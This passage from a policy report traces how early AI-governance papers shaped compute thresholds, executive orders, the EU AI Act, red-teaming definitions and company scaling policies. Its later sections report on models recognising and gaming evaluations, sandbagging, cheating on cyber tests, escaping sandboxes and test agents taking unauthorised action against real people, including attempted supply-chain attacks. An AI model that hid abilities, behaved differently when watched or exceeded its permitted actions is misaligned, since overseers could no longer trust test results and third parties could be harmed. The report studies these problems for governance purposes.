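2. Officials would presume that any model above the threshold was very capable, and its developer would have to notify them.
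3. The developer could try to rebut the presumption.
4. Officials could also designate a model below the threshold, for example after a warning from scientists.

Much of this resembles the frontier regulation paper, which also raised concerns about capabilities that nobody predicted and suggested computing as a proxy for them. The presidency attributed the measure to "very recent research" without naming any. This is good evidence that the idea of a computing threshold came from researchers, but the frontier regulation paper was not the only one proposing it. RCG, a group that works on global catastrophic risks, suggested 10^24 FLOP to the EU's negotiators, a level that only seven models then exceeded. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* traces the general idea to GovAI, though the reference it gives for this is a study of trends in computing. It also quotes the frontier regulation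 paper's figure of 10^26 as a forerunner of the EU's.

The rest of the design has precedents in earlier EU laws. The Digital Services Act of 2022 imposed ordinary duties on all online platforms and extra ones, including managing "systemic risks", on the very largest. A developer's right to rebut its designation resembles a procedure in the Digital Markets Act. The AI Act's drafters could have taken the tiers and the term "systemic risk" from these laws without reading any paper on frontier AI.

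The tiers also made political sense. Stricter duties would fall mainly on the leading developers, most of them outside Europe, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*. After the talks of 24 October, Parliament seemed ready to accept the tiers instead of uniform rules for all foundation models. The deal nearly collapsed on 10 November, when Germany, France and Italy refused to accept tighter rules for foundation models (Bareis, 2023). They wanted "mandatory self-regulation" instead, according to a summary of the negotiating positions by Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models. Mistral AI, a French developer, had complained loudly about the cost of complying.

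Negotiators settled the question during a 22-hour session on 6 and 7 December. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* described the outcome as close to a Commission compromise, which kept a stricter tier but gave codes of conduct a large role. The negotiators had discussed thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) reported that the agreed text automatically classed a model as systemic if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

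The final Act is slightly less automatic. A model belongs in the tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The Commission can also designate a model that has equivalent capabilities or impact, using criteria in an annex. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that a highly capable model must also pose a systemic risk, as the Act defines it elsewhere, to belong in the tier.

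That definition covers more than the catastrophes described in the papers. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) quotes the Act's examples, which include major accidents and disruption of critical sectors, but also harm to democratic processes and the spread of false or discriminatory content. It is unclear how far these broader risks count, because the definition is limited to risks "specific to" high-impact capabilities, and much smaller models can already write false or discriminatory text.

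The systemic-risk tier is therefore graded "binding". The papers may have contributed to the choice of computing power as the measure, but other factors better explain the two-tier structure and the decision to regulate models.

### The wording of Order 14110

The American evidence is stronger because it comes from specific wording. Anderljung and colleagues gave four examples of dangerous capabilities, and Section 3(k) of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gives three examples of what makes a dual-use foundation model dangerous.

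| Danger | Frontier regulation paper, July 2023 | Order 14110, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "Allowing a non-expert to design and synthesize new biological or chemical weapons" | Making it much easier "for non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire, or use" weapons of four kinds: nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological |
| Disinformation | "highly persuasive, individually tailored, multi-modal disinformation" | No equivalent |
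| Cyberattack | "unprecedented offensive cyber capabilities that could cause catastrophic harm" | "powerful offensive cyber operations through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" |
| Loss of control | "Evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation" | "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation" |

The three dangers that appear in both texts are listed in the same sequence. The wording of the third is the strongest evidence that the executive order drew on the paper, since "through means of deception and obfuscation" is an unusual phrase that two writers would be unlikely to arrive at separately. The cyber examples look less alike, but a footnote in Anderljung and colleagues' paper warns of harm from "automation of vulnerability discovery and exploitation", which is almost exactly how the executive order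 describes the danger.

Other similarities are much weaker evidence that the order borrowed from the paper. Both texts describe models that are trained on "broad data" and generally use "self-supervision", a method in which a model learns by predicting parts of its own training data. Anderljung and colleagues credited that wording to a well-known Stanford report on foundation models, and the order's drafters could have taken it from there too.

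An older text could account for the match without the frontier regulation paper only if it contained both the unusual phrase about deception and the same sequence of examples. The idea was not new, since the frontier regulation paper cited six earlier works on the risk that AI systems might deceive the people in charge of them. The extreme-risk evaluation paper, six weeks older, also covered weapons, cyberattacks and deception, but in a longer list with a different order and different wording.

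Such a document could exist, perhaps as a memo by one of the authors or by an organisation that employed them. The authors also held a workshop on a draft and thanked 35 people for comments, including Lennart Heim. He later moved to RAND, which reportedly helped to write the order. The wording could have reached the White House in any of these ways, and in most of them it would still have come from the paper or the people around it.

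The most likely explanation is that somebody who worked on section 3(k) had a copy of the paper or a closely related text. This is the best evidence that any of the four papers affected Order 14110, but it concerns only the definition. It is not evidence that the paper persuaded the White House to issue an order or to make companies report to it.

The drafters added radiological and nuclear weapons to the list and left out disinformation, which the order handled separately through measures for labelling AI-generated content. The EU kept false content among its examples of systemic risk.

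### Counting operations

Developers can't tell from a list of dangers whether the rules will apply to a model they haven't trained yet. In an appendix, "Frontier AI Regulation" considers tests that developers could apply in advance, including a threshold for the computing power used in training. Such a threshold is simple and objective, companies already plan their computing carefully, and anyone who can afford a very large training run can probably afford to comply. More computing power also tends to produce more capable models.

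"Frontier AI Regulation" offered 10^26 FLOP as an example of a training-compute threshold and estimated that this much computing would cost nearly $100 million or more, but it made no definite recommendation. Later in its appendix, it raised the possibility of exempting models below that figure, so that universities and small companies training them could be sure the rules did not apply.

Order 14110 set the threshold for reporting to the government at 10^26 operations until the Commerce Department could write its own definition. Schuett and colleagues noted that the order's requirements covered only systems more advanced than any that existed. An official who wanted that result might well have picked the same round number independently, so the shared number is weaker evidence of borrowing than the shared phrase.

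Anderljung and colleagues had wanted to leave narrow models to other laws, but the order brought some of them into the same reporting scheme. The reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as protein sequences, was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than the general one.

To see where a model falls, engineers use a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

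A token is a word or part of a word. The 6 stands for the operations that each parameter needs for each token, about two to produce a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore takes

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

This amount of compute is 3.6 times the EU's threshold and 36% of the American one. The developer would have had to notify the Commission, but the order's general threshold would not have applied. With the same number of parameters, the model would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP. A model with 70 billion parameters and the original 15 trillion tokens would take 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP and fall below both thresholds.

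The tenfold gap between the two thresholds matters because far more companies can afford to train a model at the lower one. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and co-author of the extreme-risk evaluation paper, wrote that very few American companies had probably spent $100 million on one training run, while many had spent more than $10 million. He guessed that Mistral had also spent more than $10 million, and predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected. By February 2025, Mistral's Large 2 was above the EU's threshold, according to estimates by the research institute Epoch AI reported in LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025).

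### Why a fixed number goes stale

Anderljung and colleagues warned that a fixed threshold would miss a growing number of dangerous models as algorithms improved. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability each year, then after three years a developer could match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP using 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU's threshold.

They suggested a threshold that falls by formula, much as some American laws adjust dollar amounts for inflation. The formula could depend on how well new models did on standard tests. None of the laws and orders compared here has adopted one. Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to update its criteria regularly, until the order was revoked. The EU AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, but the threshold stays the same unless the Commission acts. The grade is therefore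 partial for a threshold that officials can adjust.

The warning has held up well. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* pointed out that smaller models with more and better training data were already beating larger ones. LexisNexis added two newer reasons for doubt. One is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The other is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and can greatly improve it after the main training run.

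But the paper paid less attention to the opposite problem. Developers have also kept spending more, so models that are no longer exceptional now exceed the threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

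The two problems call for opposite changes to the threshold. Lowering it would cover small, efficient models, but would also bring in many cheap models from the small developers whom Anderljung and colleagues wanted to exempt. Covering only the leading models would require a higher one. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities points towards raising the threshold, because the definition compares a model with the most advanced ones, which keep improving.

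The power to designate individual models can fill some of the gaps. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) recommends that the Commission use this power on ESM3, a biology model trained with 10^24 FLOP, which is a tenth of the EU's threshold. That amount of compute would have been ten times the order's threshold for biology models if ESM3's training data had counted as mainly biological sequences.

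Designating models case by case leaves developers unsure in advance whether their models will be regulated. A writer in JOLT Digest, the online companion to a Harvard law journal, argued that a qualitative test with several parts would create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation. The writer also thought that lawmakers who want a clear numerical cutoff still need to understand what it measures.

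Open-weight models create another gap, because a developer could release a model just below the threshold and somebody else could train it further until it crossed the threshold. Anderljung and colleagues suggested minimal requirements for open models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold. The EU did nearly the opposite, exempting open-source models from several duties unless they posed systemic risk.

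### The definitions in late 2026

The Act gave no figure for what counts as a general-purpose model, or for when a modified model becomes a new one, as Out-Law pointed out while the Commission was preparing guidance. The Commission supplied both in its July 2025 guidelines. Training with more than 10^23 FLOP is a sign that a model is general-purpose, if it can generate language, or images or video from text. A company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

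Order 14110 has been revoked, but two US states now use its figure of 10^26 operations as a legal threshold. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses the same computing threshold. The figure appeared as an example in an appendix to the paper, but the states could have copied it from the order.

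| Instrument | What brings a model in | How the line can move |
|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 (revoked) | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological sequence data | Commerce Department was to update it |
| Seoul commitments | General-purpose capabilities that match or exceed the most advanced | Moves as leading models improve |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk tier | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Commission can amend the number |
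| SB 53 and RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Legislatures can amend it; California must review its definition yearly from 2027 |
| Order 14409 | Results on classified tests of cyber capability | Agencies maintain the tests |

Trump's Order 14409 of June 2026 drops computing power as the test. The order calls for a "classified benchmarking process" to assess models' advanced cyber capabilities, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, and the results determine which are "covered frontier models". The Congressional Research Service noted that the order did not define that term.

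In one respect, this is closer to the 2023 papers than any computing threshold is, because officials directly test what a model can do. A small, efficient model isn't exempt just because it took little computing power to train. But officials can only test a model that already exists, and Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to know before training whether the rules would apply. The test is also classified, so developers and outside researchers can't check it. The grade is voluntary and covers only cyberattack, which is one of several dangers in the papers. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order.

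## Testing models for dangerous capabilities

Tests of hacking ability determine which models Order 14409 covers. When the malicious-use report came out in 2018, few developers tested their models for danger. Brundage and colleagues wanted developers to adopt red teaming, which was already common in computer security.

"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" repeated this advice in 2020, arguing that people who didn't build a system may find it easier to think like an attacker. Some AI companies already had red teams by then, but few had staff who could work out who might attack an AI system and how. The report suggested a community of red-teamers from many organisations, so that small companies could benefit from expertise they couldn't afford alone. It also warned that testers who all used the same approach might all miss the same flaw.

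Three years later, Order 14110 defined "AI red-teaming" in terms very close to those of the verifiable-claims report. The 2020 report described a "structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" in a plan, an organisation or a technical system, often carried out by dedicated "red teams" with an attacker's mindset and methods. The order describes "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", most often carried out by dedicated "red teams" that "adopt adversarial methods". The order's drafters had probably read the 2020 definition, either in the report or in a later document that copied it. The similar wording is about as strong as evidence of influence as the match between the frontier regulation paper and the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model.

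The drafters left out two words, "plan" and "organization". In the 2020 version, a red team could attack a company's security arrangements or its release plan as well as its model. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta criticize this kind of narrowing in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). They argue that red teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking but that AI developers have reduced it to searching for flaws in individual models, which misses problems that arise when models, users and their surroundings interact. They would keep the model tests but also red-team the whole process, from design to retirement.

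Another complaint is that the term "red-teaming" covers almost anything. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) proposes questions that every exercise should answer, including what the testers are attacking, which threat they have in mind, what would count as success, and who must fix the problems. The order's definition specifies only what the testers are attacking, so a company could satisfy it by spending a week testing whether a chatbot will swear.

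### What the evaluation paper added

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" (May 2023) was much more specific about what to look for. Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous capabilities. They proposed that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misused it or that it was misaligned (pursuing goals its developers did not intend).

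Alignment evaluations then test whether the second assumption is true. Shevlane and colleagues wanted testers to find out whether a model:

- pursues long-term goals that neither its developer nor its user gave it;
- seeks power;
- resists being shut down;
- would collude with other AI systems against human interests;
- holds out against malicious users who want its dangerous capabilities.

Asking a model whether it objects to being shut down is a weak test, because a model that answers no may act differently when it has a real opportunity to prevent the shutdown. The authors therefore suggested "honeypots", staged situations in which a model appears to have a chance to misbehave unnoticed. They also wanted researchers to study models' internal workings.

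The scheme covers a model's whole life:

1. Before a large training run, the developer tests smaller or earlier models and tries to forecast what the new one will be able to do.
2. During the run, researchers repeat the tests at regular intervals.
3. After training, the developer and outsiders test the finished model before release. Standards or regulation could set a minimum length for this period.
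4. Before employees use a highly capable model inside the company, for instance to write code, the developer may need to test it for that use too.
5. After release, testing continues, because users find new ways to use a model and developers keep updating it.

Worrying results could lead a developer to delay or stop at any of these stages (company rules on this have their own section).

Shevlane and colleagues did not claim to have invented such tests. The Alignment Research Center had already tested whether GPT-4 and Claude could spread on their own, and OpenAI's red team had tested GPT-4's hacking skills and its ability to buy certain chemicals. Google DeepMind was developing a game in which a model tries to make an unsuspecting person say a chosen word. Companies' current tests for dangerous capabilities may therefore come from this earlier work rather than from the paper, which organised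 the tests into a broader programme.

### What the order, the EU and the companies adopted

Order 14110 used an older term, "red-teaming", for the newer idea of testing models for dangerous capabilities. It told NIST to write guidelines for these tests within 270 days. Until the guidelines existed, according to the Federal Register, developers of the largest models had to report any tests they had done of whether a model could make biological weapons easier to obtain, find and exploit software flaws, use tools to influence real or virtual events, or copy or spread itself. Three of these four subjects correspond to capabilities on the evaluation paper's list. But the White House commitments of July 2023 are a likelier source, because they had already asked companies to pay attention to much the same subjects.

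The order required companies to report any of these tests they ran, but not to run them. It did require the Department of Energy to build tools for testing whether models could help with nuclear, biological and chemical threats or attacks on critical infrastructure. NIST issued draft guidelines on misuse in July 2024 and a second draft in January 2025, days before President Trump revoked the order. The order's testing provisions are therefore graded "reversed."

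The EU went further in Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods and to conduct and document adversarial testing. Among the main instruments, only the Act makes testing a binding duty for general-purpose models because of their overall capability. It does not specify which capabilities to test for, so most of the detail is in the code of practice, which requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber-offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

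The code also follows the evaluation paper closely in other ways. It separates a model's capabilities from its "propensities", just as the paper separates dangerous-capability evaluations from alignment evaluations. It calls for lighter tests at points during development and a full assessment before release, and for signatories to guard against models that hide their abilities. Given these similarities and Anderljung and Bengio's part in the drafting, the paper is more likely to have influenced the code than to have influenced any other instrument. The grade is "binding" for the duty to test and "voluntary" for the code's method of meeting that duty.

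Testing before internal use has been adopted less widely. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, but lets them choose the tests. Laws that require testing before training are even harder to find. A developer can forecast a new model's abilities from those of smaller models, but outsiders rarely learn whether it did so or how accurate the forecast was.

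Companies mostly publish their test results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model and describe its abilities, risks and safeguards. OpenAI issued one for GPT-4 in March 2023, two months before the evaluation paper. Some system cards now run to a few hundred pages, up from a few dozen, and the leading developers routinely include sections on weapons, hacking and alignment. Publication is voluntary, and companies do not always publish on time. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but took several weeks to publish its model card.

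### Which of the nine capabilities people test

Shevlane and colleagues expected testers to cover as many plausible threats as possible, but in practice testers concentrate on a few. The grades in the last column are based mainly on the published work of Britain's AI Security Institute (so named since February 2025) and on the subjects that large developers cover in their safety policies.

| Capability | Example from the evaluation paper | Testing by late 2026 |
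|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Finding and exploiting flaws in software | Routine |
| Weapons acquisition | Usable instructions for making a biological weapon | Routine for biology and chemistry |
| AI development | Adapting other models to make them more dangerous | Routine at leading developers |
| Long-horizon planning | Adjusting a long plan when obstacles appear | Routine, usually through long tasks |
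| Self-proliferation | Escaping its environment and paying for its own computing | Regular |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Convincing people to act unethically | Regular research, uneven use in release decisions |
| Deception | Keeping a lie consistent over time | Mostly within alignment evaluations |
| Situational awareness | Telling a test from real use | Mostly within alignment evaluations |
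| Political strategy | Gaining influence among many competing actors | Rare |

Cyber-offence gets the most attention. The AI Security Institute has measured how long a hacking task models can complete alone, how they perform in simulated multi-step attacks, and how they could help with fraud. To test for self-proliferation, it built RepliBench, which tests the abilities a model would need to copy itself, and SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether a model can break out of the closed environment it runs in. In biology, it tested in October 2026 whether coding agents could rebuild specialised tools from limited published information.

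The institute published large experiments on persuasion in *Science* in December 2025, and the EU code requires signatories to assess manipulation. But in April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories that can hold up a release, saying it would handle it through its usage rules instead. A company can therefore know that its model is very persuasive without treating this as a reason to delay its release.

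The institute's list of publications from February 2024 to October 2026 contains no test of political strategy. It did study chatbots and voters, but it examined whether people who used chatbots became better or worse informed. The evaluation paper suggested using forecasting competitions about world affairs, and researchers do measure how well models forecast, but nobody has turned the scores into an established danger test. One probable reason is that a hacking test has a clear result, since the model either controls the network or doesn't. It is much harder to define what a model would have to do to show that it could win power in a country, or to test that safely. The overall grade for the nine is partial.

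### Government testers and their access to models

On the second day of the Bletchley summit, ten countries, the EU and a group of leading AI companies agreed to cooperate on testing new models for national security, safety and societal risks, both before and after release. China had signed the summit's declaration but did not join this agreement. The British and American governments each announced a testing institute the same week. Shevlane and colleagues had suggested that governments invest in outside evaluators, and the two governments went further by setting up their own. The agreement was much weaker than the mandatory external audits that Shevlane and colleagues had also proposed, because it gave testers no right of access to models and did not require companies to wait for the results before release.

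The British institute began testing unreleased models soon afterwards, according to its progress report of February 2024. In April 2024, however, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet given it early access to their new models, and that Google DeepMind had allowed only limited access. Both accounts can be true, since testing one company's unreleased model would be enough to say that pre-release testing had begun, but it would fall far short of the arrangement that ministers described at Bletchley.

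Access improved later in 2024. The British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and the companies could use the results in deciding whether to release the models. The institutes published their findings in November and December, after both models were on sale, so the public could not use them to question that decision.

By December 2025, the AI Security Institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years. Not all of these were tested before release, because the institute also tests models that are already available. It can test open-weight models such as China's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro without the developer's permission, but for closed models it depends on what it calls "voluntary collaborations". Through these, it has run alignment tests on an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 and attacked the internal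 systems that companies use to monitor their models. It signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind in 2025 and announced another collaboration with Microsoft in May 2026.

In the United States, NIST signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that gave its institute access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other leading developers. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and directed it towards national-security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. CAISI still works with the British institute. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found it less capable at hacking than the leading closed American models.

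Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, then offered a more formal route for government access to frontier models. Access is voluntary and lasts for up to 30 days. Trump had cancelled a signing ceremony on 21 May because he thought an earlier draft could weaken America's lead in AI. Tom's Hardware reported that the draft contained a 90-day window for government access. According to The Next Web, the draft would have made the government's review mandatory and given it formal authority to evaluate frontier models.

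*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) sets a maximum window of 30 days, whereas Shevlane and colleagues had suggested a minimum period for testing before release. The order also counts the 30 days back from the date when a developer plans to share its model with "other trusted partners", which may be some time before the public gets it. The government and the developer choose these partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can use the model to strengthen their defences. The order does not require officials to test a model during the window or to publish anything if they do.

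A developer can ask the government whether its unfinished model is likely to qualify, but the director of the National Security Agency makes the final decision. The Congressional Research Service identified three possible gaps in the scheme: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, and the review might be too short to find the risks. The first is the most serious, because companies that expect a bad result have the strongest reason to decline.

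In Britain and the United States, companies can choose whether to let the government test their models before release. Only the EU has the legal power to demand access to a general-purpose model and evaluate it.

### The December 2026 cyber tests

The British AI Security Institute's test of two OpenAI models shows what government testing can now do when a company cooperates. In the spring of 2026, the institute's main test of a complete cyberattack was "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with weak defences and 32 steps between the start and full control. In April, the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model completed 16.

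The institute spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Zero Energy had no planted weak point to guarantee that a way in existed. According to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to see whether a model could discover an attack path for itself in a network that experts had designed to be secure.

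| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed theories about the network, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour that the institute had not seen in its earlier simulations.

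The model succeeded twelve times in a row. Its true success rate in this test was probably above 78%, since a model with that rate would have only about a 5% chance of doing so (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching the network. Repeating the test does not correct for these problems because they affected every run, so the result does not show how often the same model would succeed against a correctly configured network with people defending it.

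The institute also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. This is the right way to measure what a model can do, and Shevlane and colleagues had recommended drawing out hidden abilities. A thief who stole the model could also remove the safeguards, and a user might find a way round them. But Shevlane and colleagues wanted models tested both with and without safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that its results do not show how the models perform with safeguards on, as in public use.

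Other evidence is consistent with the institute's. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks involving real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on the easy tasks, and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any tasks in the most difficult group, called Elite, so Irregular's test can still measure improvements in the success rate. Zero Energy, at least in its present form, can only show whether a better model solves it faster or more cheaply, because the success rate is already 100%.

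The evaluation paper had recommended tests with a wide range of difficulty so that researchers could watch a model approach a danger threshold. On Zero Energy, one OpenAI model scored zero and the next got full marks. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said he and his colleagues had expected the test to last much longer.

The result did help OpenAI decide whether its models had "Critical" cyber capability. Under its safety policy, a model has this capability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. It later rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical, and the institute said its results supported that rating for both models. Zero Energy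 is direct evidence for the second part of the definition, but much less direct for the first, which concerns many real systems.

The timing was similar to that of the 2024 tests. The institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI launched the model within days, and the results came out on 1 December. The institute was able to show in those four days that the model could break into the network. Four days would be a short time to establish that a model lacks an ability, because a better method might have succeeded where the testers' attempts failed.

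### Tests that models recognise

Shevlane and colleagues listed reasons why a dangerous model might pass its tests. It might have abilities that nobody knew how to bring out, or it might behave well because it detected that it was being tested. They also warned that people might trust good results too much and release a risky model because of them.

The paper illustrated the first of these problems with GPT-3. Months after its release, researchers found that it performed much better if they got it to reason step by step. The same problem now arises with computing power. Tests usually limit how much computing an agent may use, and the AI Security Institute found in 2026 that raising the limit changed which tasks agents could solve and how fast the field appeared to be advancing. A model that fails under a low limit may succeed under a higher one, and a determined attacker may be willing to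 pay for the extra computing.

In 2023, the second problem was mostly a prediction. Joe Needham and colleagues measured it in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 records of models at work, some from tests and some from real use. Given one record of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance and 92% for the human comparison group.

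A model's ability to recognise a test does not prove that it behaves differently because of it, but Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 has better evidence that this happens. In about 13% of the conversations in one automated set of alignment tests, the model's responses mentioned that it might be in a test. When researchers weakened the internal signals connected with this suspicion, the model behaved worse in some of the tests, so at least part of its good behaviour had depended on recognising a test.

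The British institute later tested whether Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 would sabotage safety research if they worked as coding assistants in an AI company. It found no confirmed case of sabotage. Opus 4.5 said less often than Sonnet 4.5 that it might be in a test, but both models could tell tests from real use when the researchers asked. So a model that seldom mentions tests may still be able to recognise them.

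Disguising tests better may not help for long. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, inside one of its closed test environments. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent identified the institute and one of the human operators, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. The experiment shows that the environment contained these clues, but not that models look for them during ordinary tests.

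A model could also deliberately do badly on a capability test, which researchers call sandbagging. In an exercise the institute ran in December 2025, one team trained some models to hide their abilities, and another team used ten methods to try to identify those models. The second team could not reliably tell which models were sandbagging.

Sandbagging casts doubt on a model's failures in capability tests, but not on its successes. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the simulated network 12 times, so it has that ability whether or not it recognized the test. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is weaker evidence, because a model that could have succeeded but deliberately failed would have got the same score. Nothing suggests that this happened, but a policy that permits release when a model fails a dangerous-capability test relies on this kind of result. Alignment evaluations are more vulnerable to deception, because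 a model that is only pretending to be well-behaved can act the same throughout as one that is.

A successful result can overstate a model's skill if the model cheated. In July 2026, the institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, meaning that models sometimes reached the goal by a route the test was not supposed to allow. Cheating is also evidence about alignment, because a model that ignores the rules of a test may ignore other rules.

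Shevlane and colleagues also warned that testing could itself do harm. For example, a badly run self-proliferation test could end with the model actually spreading. A less extreme accident happened in 2026, when AI agents in a routine cyber test at the British institute took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident and later published an investigation into why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). It also found that GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. By October the institute had tightened the security of its test environments and said that more work remained.

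## Company rules for acting on test results

Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to decide in advance how to act on the results of such tests. In their July 2023 paper, they sketched four classes of model, with a rule for releasing each.

| Class | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that can answer some school-level biology questions | No extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | An assistant that reads and combines scientific papers as well as a person, but has no new insights | Careful monitoring, and limits on giving the model's weights (its trained parameters) to high-risk parties, perhaps for 12 months |
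| Some severe risks, some safe uses | An assistant that helps to create vaccines but, without safeguards, could also predict which pathogens would escape them | Release only with strong safeguards, such as identity checks on customers, limits on fine-tuning and bans on some uses |
| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably prevent | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture by itself | No release; protect the model from theft and consider deleting it |

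Because a model's risk class can change after release, Anderljung and colleagues suggested repeating a shorter risk assessment regularly (for example, every three months) and before every large update. They also wanted developers to be able to withdraw a model at short notice, which is impossible once people have downloaded the weights.

Under the stricter practices suggested for frontier models, developers would use state-of-the-art security and might have to reach certain safety milestones before starting a training run. They would also avoid large jumps in capability. To prevent such jumps, a standard could limit the computing power for a new model to some multiple of what was used for the largest model already known to be safe, adjusted for better algorithms.

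Shevlane and colleagues had gone further on training two months earlier. They wrote that a developer should delay a planned training run, or pause one under way, if test results were worrying enough. The developer could then study the cause, change the data or the training method, or train a smaller model. To make pausing easier, they advised developers to have other work ready for the idle computers and not to promise customers or investors a particular model by a particular date.

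They also warned that their own advice could backfire, because developers who keep discarding models that fail safety tests may gradually select training methods that produce models that only appear safe.

### The first company policies

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, about eleven weeks after the frontier regulation paper. Anthropic (2023) defined AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, and put its then-current model, Claude 2, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself.

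Each level required security measures before Anthropic trained a model at that level, and further measures before release. A level 3 model had to withstand attacks by experts trying to get seriously dangerous help from it. If tests showed that a model was close to the next level and the security measures were not ready, Anthropic would pause training. If the model had already passed that level, the company would lock down the weights, and senior staff would meet to decide whether to delete them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

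OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk with safeguards in place was medium or lower, and would continue developing it only if that risk was high or lower. It described pausing as a last resort. The company's leadership would make these decisions, and the board could reverse them. A review, *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed it but argued that the thresholds for "critical" were too high, and that the framework would work only if OpenAI honoured its spirit.

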